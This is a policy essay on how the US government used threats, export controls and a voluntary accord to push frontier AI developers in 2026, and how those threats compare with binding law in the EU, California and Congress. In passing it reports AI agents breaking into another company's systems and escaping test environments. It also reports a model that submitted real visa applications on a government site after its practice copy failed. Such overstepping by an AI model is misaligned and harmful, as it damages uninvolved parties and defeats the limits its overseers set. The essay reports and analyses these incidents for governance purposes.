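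Some other effects were less useful to the government. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers because they feared export controls. One adviser who works with major developers said they were "walking on eggshells". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said it had almost completely stopped new releases. Fable 5 returned within days, so the stoppage was brief, at least for Anthropic. But Khan's complaint about opacity is serious, because a company that is afraid to ask officials what they want is less likely to do it.

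### Who tests the models

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, is supposed to give officials technical evidence about new models. In June, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they put the executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In April, days after a former Anthropic researcher started as the centre's director, the White House had asked the new director to resign. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic.

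In October a White House official said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, and blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays this from The Information. A month later, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two unnamed former officials who said that CAISSI staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

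Moving the testers closer to the president could help them. Some people think the White House could give their centre more money and influence. AP reports that it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Critics worry that officials will alter or suppress findings for political reasons. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it now that the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

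The arrangement could also make threats less effective. If the testers answer to the officials who decide on sanctions, a developer may fear that the testers will find a problem whenever those officials want one, however good its safeguards are. The White House could reassure developers by letting the centre publish its test methods and a summary of each result, without details that would help an attacker.

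### The White House Accord

The administration went back to voluntary promises in the autumn. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. AP lists them as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

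The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its wording, including a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates for some of the work, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters.

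| Layer | What each company promised in September | What the White House announced on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons, and for behaviour the company did not intend | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
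| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Let an independent body assess the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived by 4 December. The companies "committed" to the minimum standards but will only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

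Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore look for an auditor whose methods it likes. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

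Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public checks. The December dates are more precise than most of the 2023 promises, since anyone can tell whether a company has announced hiring an auditor. But "minimum standards" is still vague enough for each company to define for itself. Nvidia mainly sells chips but has made the same promises as Anthropic, and the public may never learn what the auditors find.

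The accord contains a faint threat of legislation, because the signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. But on the day he signed it, Trump said that he would never stifle the technology and would not support calls for guardrails. In Segerson's model, a company that believed him would put the chance of a new law close to zero.

### What can threats take credit for?

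A company may adopt a safeguard because its customers want it or because it fears lawsuits. Segerson's full model includes both motives. Suppose the $40 million safeguard would bring in $25 million of extra business and lower the chance of a $500 million legal loss from 7% to 3%, which is worth another $20 million. The total benefit of $45 million exceeds the cost, so the company would build the safeguard without any threat. An official who had threatened the company the week before could still claim that the threat caused the decision.

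A voluntary scheme can seem to work because companies were already changing. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995, and they did so early. But the agency measured the reduction from 1988, so it counted cuts that companies had made before it asked. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna concluded in 2007 that the participants' releases had been falling anyway.

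Customers give developers a weaker motive for some kinds of AI safety than for others. Segerson found that markets work badly when buyers cannot judge a product's safety even after using it. A business that uses Claude or ChatGPT can see whether the model refuses a dangerous request, but not whether the developer isolates its experiments properly. And if an experiment escapes, the victim may be a company that never bought anything from the developer, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Threats or legal duties are more likely to matter for safeguards like isolation.

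Public threats may have contributed to the accord's controls, but there is no good way to separate their effect from that of other pressures. AP notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. After their agents' break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted to keep their customers and avoid lawsuits, and the FTC was already investigating. On the day of the accord, Sam Altman said, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before.

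Early access for government testers is better evidence that threats change what companies do, because it brings a developer little extra business and may delay a release. The threat probably led Anthropic to promise federal testers earlier access to future models, though the company already worked with them before the June controls.

Anthropic also refused officials' two clearest demands of 2026, Hegseth's February ultimatum and the June request to take down its models. The simple model can explain the first refusal, despite the size of the threatened loss, if the company thought the sanctions would fail in court, or if giving in would have hurt it much more than the engineering work, since it might have lost employees who joined because of its principles. The June refusal is harder to judge because it is unclear whether officials told Anthropic what the penalty would be.

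On this evidence, threats were more effective at changing the behaviour of companies that saw Anthropic punished than at making Anthropic give way. However, the public record probably overstates how often threats fail. When a company withdraws a feature after a phone call from officials, the officials have no reason to send a letter and the company has no reason to tell the press. Refusals are much more likely to lead to court cases and news reports.

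Threats can also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that nobody else knows about, and thinks that reporting it would raise the chance of the $360 million shutdown from 2% to 15%. Reporting would then have an expected cost of $46.8 million, so the developer has a strong incentive to fix the problem quietly, which would leave other companies exposed to the same technique. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. American pilots who accidentally break a rule can now generally avoid a fine or suspension if they report it within ten days and did not cause an accident or commit a crime. The Super Intelligence Force has told developers to report incidents, but it has not publicly offered them similar protection.

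## Under what political conditions would a US government act?

On the public record, federal agencies imposed sanctions on an American frontier developer twice in 2026. Both times it was Anthropic, which had just refused an official demand. Accidents, opinion polls and appeals from developers have led mostly to speeches, investigations and voluntary promises.

### What Trump has said and done

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025 but took more than 16 months to sign a fuller order of his own, according to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In the meantime, Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, he ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court and asked David Sacks to draft a single federal law to replace them.

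Trump sounded more open to controls in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July, eight days after the disclosure, he said his administration was weighing AI controls, but warned that the country also had to stay ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

By mid-September Trump's tone had changed. Dario Amodei published an essay on Saturday 12 September that called for slower development, and on Monday Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. The same month he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes Trump telling Huang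 over the speakerphone that AI would not take over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax."

Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September and announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. On 6 November, three days after his party lost both chambers of Congress, he told 60 Minutes that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on AI safety. When Ross Douthat mentioned industry leaders who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%, Trump said that the risk was "not nearly as real as they talk" and could be managed, according to Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns*.

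Trump did not say which guardrails he had in mind. His June order set up a scheme for testing new models, but the scheme is voluntary, and he has fought the binding rules that states have written. Lautier remarks that Trump doesn't mind only the guardrails that nobody has written yet, which is slightly unfair given the June order.

Trump spoke more favourably of controls after an accident and after an election defeat, and less favourably after a call for a slowdown. He has made too few statements to prove a pattern, and they don't reliably predict what his officials do. For example, the June letter to Anthropic came ten days after he signed the order for a voluntary scheme. By 4 December, no binding federal rule on how American companies train or release models had followed his remarks of July or November. He has been consistent about China, which he brought up every time.

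### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said in September that he would model an AI force on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Congress created the Space Force in 2019 as a branch of the military. The Super Intelligence Force is a committee of officials, and any power it has comes from the agencies they run.

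Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. He was a Wall Street lawyer for many years, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and later ran the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the six runs the Commerce Department, so to repeat the June controls, the Force would have to persuade Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to sign another letter,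 or get Trump to tell him to.

Clayton has 120 days, until 1 February 2027 counting from 4 October, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. The charter requires the Force to review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and to propose a stronger federal response "under existing authorities", according to The Wall Street Journal's account as relayed in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That phrase suggests that Trump wanted to make better use of the powers he already has. Clayton could still recommend a new law, since he must also advise on the government's overall role.

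The Force's first work was responding to an accident at Anthropic. The company was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the official response. The Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, and at its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Michael in charge of designing a way to report them. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training.

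Clayton has gone further than Trump in his statements about developers' duties. On 17 October he said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force is considering mandatory reporting. If it recommends that, Trump could probably impose at least part of it without Congress by reviving the power Biden used in 2023.

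The rest of the Force's work is at an early stage. It has set up committees on reporting, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Sacks will lead a study of AI risks with outside experts, including Nobel laureates. He has already dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, so if his study found that the risks are serious, that finding would carry unusual weight in the White House. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes its aim of protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. On that description, the task force would more often protect developers than investigate them.

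### Why Anthropic and not OpenAI?

In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models over a jailbreak that had caused no reported damage. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and no similar order against OpenAI became public. The department can impose such an order privately, through an "is informed" letter, so OpenAI could have received one about an unreleased model. A letter about a model on sale would have been hard to hide, because OpenAI would have had to cut off its foreign users. Trump also chose Anthropic, not OpenAI, when he gave an example in September of his administration stopping a company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

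Two other cases help with the comparison: OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June and Anthropic's visa accident.

| Case | Where the danger arose | What the company did | What the federal government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A jailbreak in Fable 5, which was on public sale | Declined to withdraw the models | Imposed export controls for 18 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June | No specific incident reported; release was close | Limited the release | Applied informal pressure; no known order |
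| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | An internal test | Disclosed the attack and published reports on it | Trump said he was weighing controls; the FTC later demanded documents; no known order |
| Anthropic's visa applications, disclosed in October | An internal test | Reported it to the government | Told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat; no known order |

The kind of danger explains the difference better than the amount of harm, since the July attack was real and the June danger was mostly hypothetical. In June, officials feared that customers would misuse Fable 5, and they could prevent that by getting it off the market. In July, the danger came from OpenAI's own experiment. An export letter would have locked out foreign customers and some foreign staff, but American engineers could still have repeated the test. The attack was also over by the time OpenAI disclosed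 it, so officials had no emergency to end.

The companies' responses differed too. If Axios' source on the government's thinking is right, Anthropic could have avoided the June order by pausing access. Two weeks later, OpenAI did roughly what officials wanted with GPT-5.6, and it is not known to have received a letter. OpenAI's openness in July is weaker evidence of a cooperative attitude because, as far as is known, nobody had asked it to withdraw a profitable product.

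Anthropic's supporters find it most natural to explain the government's action in June by the company's bad relations with the administration. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and Judge Lin has since ruled that officials retaliated against it in February. But the visa accident counts against this explanation. In October, Anthropic admitted that its model had been filing forms on a government website, and officials told it to clean up and prevent a repeat. An administration looking for any excuse to shut the company down could have used that one, even though it was weak. Bad relations may still have mattered in June, perhaps by making officials less patient during the 90 minutes they gave Anthropic to comply.

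These four cases fit the view that the government imposes export controls when a developer refuses to withdraw a model it has already released to the public. They cannot rule out favouritism, because the only company that refused was also the one officials disliked. A better test would be a case where a developer on good terms with the White House refused to withdraw a dangerous model, but that has not happened.

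### Accidents

Accidents have often moved Congress to regulate other industries. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Supporters of drug-safety regulation already had a bill, which Congress had been arguing over since 1933. Within a year of the deaths, Congress passed a law that made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and most Americans had probably never heard of the victim. California officials said it fell below the threshold for the state's existing reporting rules, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI also notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers,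 and the companies involved. An accident can create political pressure only if people hear about it, and a developer may prevent that by keeping quiet about a near miss.

After the accidents of 2026, federal officials demanded documents, published voluntary advice and began designing a reporting system. They are not known to have ordered any company to stop testing or training.

### What voters want

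Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, the week before Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

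The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample, but it would be roughly five points for Republicans if they made up about a third of it. It is therefore safer to say that Republicans are split than that most are worried. Even a split is awkward for a president who calls such worries a hoax.

About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is easy to support because nobody has to give anything up for it. People who think AI is moving too fast might still oppose an order that took away a model they use at work or let Chinese companies catch up. Slightly fewer than half gave high importance to competing with China, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Trump therefore seems to care about the rivalry more than the average voter does, though Republicans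 ranked it higher than Democrats did.

Voters have not yet given either party much reason to act on these views. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23% thought Democrats would do a better job, 21% thought Republicans would, and 39% trusted neither. In exit polls from the November elections, nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to The News International's *What will change now that Democrats won 2026 Midterm elections?* (2026).

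**Opposition to data centres** is separate from opposition to AI development, although Trump spoke of a single conspiracy against both. People who oppose a data centre near their home mostly worry about electricity demand, utility bills and other local effects, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power station or building in another county, but its next model would be just as capable, so this would do little for people who fear losing control of AI. Halting one dangerous training run would also do little to lower electricity bills, because the data centre could use the same chips to serve customers.

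The two groups may still vote for the same candidates and support some of the same legislation. But high electricity bills are closer to the issues that decided the November elections, so Congress may well regulate who pays for the electricity long before it regulates training.

### China

Trump's case against slowing down is that China will build powerful AI whatever the United States does. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS, adding that this would put the United States at an unbelievable disadvantage. Clayton made the case better when he told The Wall Street Journal that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, and that being first would put the country in a better position to deal with them.

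Clayton's argument works only if the United States uses its lead at some point. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals. They could spend two months testing a new model and still be six months ahead. If they never slow down for any danger, the lead keeps China behind but does nothing to stop an American system from going wrong. However, nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, and a rival might speed up when it sees the leader pause. These are good reasons to keep pauses short and aimed at particular dangers, but much weaker reasons to deny the government the power to order them.

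Trump also said that China has no guardrails, which is wrong. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. But these rules focus heavily on political content, so they may do little to slow the training of powerful models, and he could be right on that narrower point.

An agreement with China would answer much of his argument. Sam Altman said in September that developers would need the government's help with international coordination. Trump hosted President Xi in Washington that month and later described him as very keen on AI. But Cybernews reports that Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing it.

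Rivalry with China has also been the administration's justification for acting. Lutnick based the June letter partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and in November BIS restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies. Fear of China has made officials more willing to limit who can use American AI, but less willing to limit how fast American companies build it. A developer is more likely to face controls if officials think a foreign adversary is obtaining its model than if they think the model is dangerous in American hands.

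The same is true of spying. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Clayton cited the case as an example of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say that a foreign state was behind it. Police and prosecutors could act quickly because planting a bug is an ordinary crime.

### The economy

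Newsday reports that building data centres and other AI infrastructure has accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Trump wrote the day he dismissed new guardrails. Share prices had slipped that morning in response to a chief executive's essay, because slower AI development would mean fewer orders for chips and building materials. A president would expect a much worse reaction to a federal order that stopped several companies from training. Controls on one company's models are far less risky for the economy, and that company's competitors may gain customers.

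Technology shares then lost more than $1 trillion in the last week of October without any such order, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026). A longer slump would weaken the argument that safety rules threaten growth, because there would be less growth to lose. But it could also make a nervous government more protective of the remaining companies.

A crash also might not lead to safety rules. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress passed a law about banks and financial markets, because that was where people had lost their money. The SEC's enforcement director responded to the October fall by warning companies to tell investors the truth about their AI spending. If investors lost their savings in an AI crash, Congress would probably also start with rules to protect investors.

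### When developers ask for restraint

Businesses usually fight regulation, and politicians who want it have to overcome their opposition. In September 2026, however, the heads of several leading developers asked for more government oversight, and the president turned them down.

Amodei argued in his essay for slowing down because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk also supported slowing down, and Microsoft published a code of conduct for keeping AI under human control.

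Trump's reply suggests that opposition from developers was not what had been holding him back. But the industry is divided. Huang still advises the president, and developers would need fewer of his company's chips if they slowed down.

Sacks objects that large developers would gain from the rules they ask for, and he is partly right. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $30 million a year, a hypothetical figure, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion and 60% for one that takes in $50 million. A limit on the pace of development could also help the leaders by stopping challengers from catching up.

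Congress could exempt small developers from costly paperwork. Exempting challengers from a pause would be harder to justify, because they would be free to build the same dangerous models. The companies may be telling the truth about the danger, whatever their motives. A president who distrusts them can ask his own testers to check, which is better than assuming the danger is invented.

The developers' efforts had some effect. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies and Trump signed the White House Accord, but it does not include Amodei's main request, a limit on the pace of development.

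### A Democratic Congress

After the 3 November midterms, Democrats will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote, but they will still need Republican help to pass most of them.

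If the Senate keeps its rule that most bills need 60 votes to proceed, 54 Democrats would need six Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With everyone present, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House. WSVN's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump promised on election night to veto Democratic legislation, but his remark on 60 Minutes three days later suggests that he might make an exception for AI.

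Democrats would first have to agree among themselves. Their new members include at least five backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, and moderates who won in states that Trump had carried. Mesa notes that in 2021 the party held the presidency and both chambers but still failed to pass President Biden's main spending plan because its members disagreed. Party leaders have found it easier to criticize Trump on AI than to settle on a policy. In September, Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared the situation to driving along a dark, winding road with the headlights off while the president dozed.

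Republicans are also divided. Trump, Sacks and Michael distrust new regulation, but Clayton is considering mandatory reporting, and many Republicans want stronger export controls. Cybernews reports that lawmakers from both parties have called for more action after recent warnings from researchers. A bill on foreign access or incident reporting would therefore have a better chance of reaching 60 votes than one that slowed American companies.

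Trump wants a single federal law to replace the state laws that he has told the Justice Department to challenge. Democrats could support such a law in return for binding safety duties, and many companies would welcome one set of rules. But Democrats from states such as California might refuse to give up their existing laws for a weaker federal one.

Democrats do not need Trump's signature to investigate his administration, and their leaders have already said they will. Committees could demand the technical evidence behind the June letter, which the government has not published. Officials who expect to explain a threat under oath may make fewer threats, or at least keep better records of their reasons. Engadget also expects the new majorities to look into companies that courted Trump. A developer that quietly gives in to a phone call from the White House may have to tell a committee what officials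 asked for and what it got in return.

Clayton's report is due about four weeks after the new Congress takes office. If he recommends mandatory incident reporting, Democrats could pass a bill requiring it with some Republican support. The president's response to the bill would show whether he meant what he said about guardrails.

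## How do threats compare with formal regulation?

The new Congress could replace some of the administration's threats with binding rules. Legal scholars have debated since the 1990s whether binding rules are always better than threats, mostly in the context of threats to companies that sell drugs, toys and telephone services.

### The argument over agency threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threats can work better than rules when an industry is changing quickly and regulators do not yet understand it. An agency that writes a rule at that stage may lock a bad guess into law for years, and companies may spend more years fighting it in court. If the agency waits, the industry settles its habits before the public has any say. With a warning letter or a speech, officials can push companies now and change course later. Wu thought threats were much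 harder to justify in mature industries.

One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to let customers use whatever applications they liked. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company agreed to follow Powell's principles, which no rule required it to do, and paid $15,000. Brito (2014) objected in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* that courts later found the FCC had no authority to impose such requirements.

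The formal rules that followed were not much more stable. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2010, 2015 and 2024. Courts struck down most of the 2010 rules and all of the 2024 ones, and the FCC itself repealed the 2015 rules.

Frontier AI is close to the kind of industry Wu described. A rule written in early 2025 to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers would not have covered the agents that escaped their test environments in 2026.

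Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, calls such threats "arm-twisting". His paper *The Little Agency That Could* (2008) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used warning letters to accuse companies of violations and set short deadlines for correcting them. At one time, the FDA also told government buyers to stop dealing with the company in the meantime. Few drug makers could afford to lose those sales, because the federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs. If a company sued, the FDA argued that there was no final decision for a judge to review. Noah found only one case in which a court let a challenge proceed because of such a purchasing freeze.

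Companies also feared that the FDA would punish them for complaining. Noah cites a survey reported in 1993 in which 84% of respondents had held back potentially legitimate complaints for that reason. At least one congressman thought the accusations of retaliation were premature, but Noah argues that companies give in if they believe the accusations, whether or not they are true. He accepts that many threats are just an easier way to do what Congress has authorized, but he objects when an agency uses them to get something it could not lawfully order.

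Brito thinks Wu offers a false choice between a premature rule and doing nothing, because an agency can also investigate, hold workshops or issue an emergency rule. He also argues that a mistaken threat does harm if companies obey it. His example is Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy from 2009. Children swallowed them and suffered blocked intestines. The company changed its labels, added warnings and agreed to a recall, but it still went out of business, which Brito blames on threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

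But the danger to children was real, and formal regulation dealt with it badly. The commission adopted a rule on such magnets in 2014, a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016, and injuries rose. The commission did not adopt a new rule until 2022.

Wu's best argument is that the content of rules may go out of date, but Noah's is mostly about procedure, which goes out of date much more slowly. Congress does not need to know what next year's models can do to require officials to give reasons, hear the company within days, and treat the same flaw the same way in two companies' products.

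Legislators make threats too. Halfteck's draft article *Legislative Threats* (2006) examined ten cases, including threats to pass a law unless an industry changed its ways. He thought the resulting bargains were fast and good at drawing information out of companies. But a few legislators can use a threat to get something most of Congress would vote against. Threats also bypass the president's veto and judicial review, because no law is passed. Halfteck concluded that the long-term damage to democratic government outweighed the benefits in every case.

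In *Governance by Shakedown*, Pollack (2026) suggests how to tell whether the Trump administration is enforcing the law or extorting concessions. In ordinary enforcement, officials investigate before they punish, choose targets based on evidence, and demand a remedy related to the violation. In a shakedown, they do the harm first and offer relief in return for something only loosely connected to the accusation. Pollack classifies the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a shakedown. The June letter to Anthropic is harder to classify, because the harm came before any hearing but the demand to fix or withdraw the model matched the accusation that its safeguards were weak.

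In 2025 President Trump issued orders against five law firms. Four sued and won, while the fifth, Paul Weiss, made a deal. Eight more firms then settled without having been formally targeted, and the nine firms that settled promised nearly $1 billion in legal services between them. These settlements weaken Wu's argument that a company can simply test a threat by not complying. If nine elite law firms wouldn't test a threat that their competitors were beating in court, a small AI developer probably won't either.

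### The binding rules in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

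The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model before releasing it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects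 employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois went further in 2026 with a law requiring large developers to undergo independent audits.

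California's maximum fine is $1 million. One such fine would barely affect a company with annual revenue of $14 billion, which takes in that much about every 38 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $420 million. Neither California nor New York lets an official take a model off the market just because its safeguards are weak.

### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

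The strictest federal proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. It would limit future computing power but would not stop a developer from training on chips it already has.

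On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Like California's law, it would cover developers with revenue above $500 million and require them to publish a safety plan. It would add an independent audit every six months by licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored one duty for a year could owe $365 million.

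The draft would also give the Commerce Department's testing centre $300 million over three years, about ten times its current annual budget. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, though they could still regulate how people use it. The audits and the broadest limits on states would then expire unless Congress renewed them.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would give regulators better evidence than California's law does, but Congress could let the audits lapse just as models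 become more dangerous.

Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a narrower override of state laws in March. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that her draft would displace them only where they conflict with it. Some of her requirements, such as political bias audits for providers of high-risk systems, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws did poorly. Senators rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, which drew threats of lawsuits. Supporters of a single national law fairly complain that companies have to follow dozens of different rules. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, pointed out that overriding state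 laws gets harder as more states pass them.

None of these federal proposals had become law by 4 December. Any bill still pending when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then have at least 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, two fewer than the first results suggested. It is unclear who would write a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think the states may act before Congress.

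### One weak safeguard under four systems

Suppose a large American developer releases a model in the United States and Europe. Three days later, a security company shows that a simple prompt gets the model to write working attack code. Nobody has been hurt yet, and the developer thinks the problem is minor and wants to keep selling the model while it works on a fix.

The quickest response is a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence. The commerce secretary could sign it without ever showing the company the evidence behind it. The requirement would apply to foreign users, but the developer might have to cut off all users, as Anthropic did in June. The restriction would last until officials lifted it. The company could go to court, but it would have to raise a constitutional claim or show that the government had obviously abused the statute.

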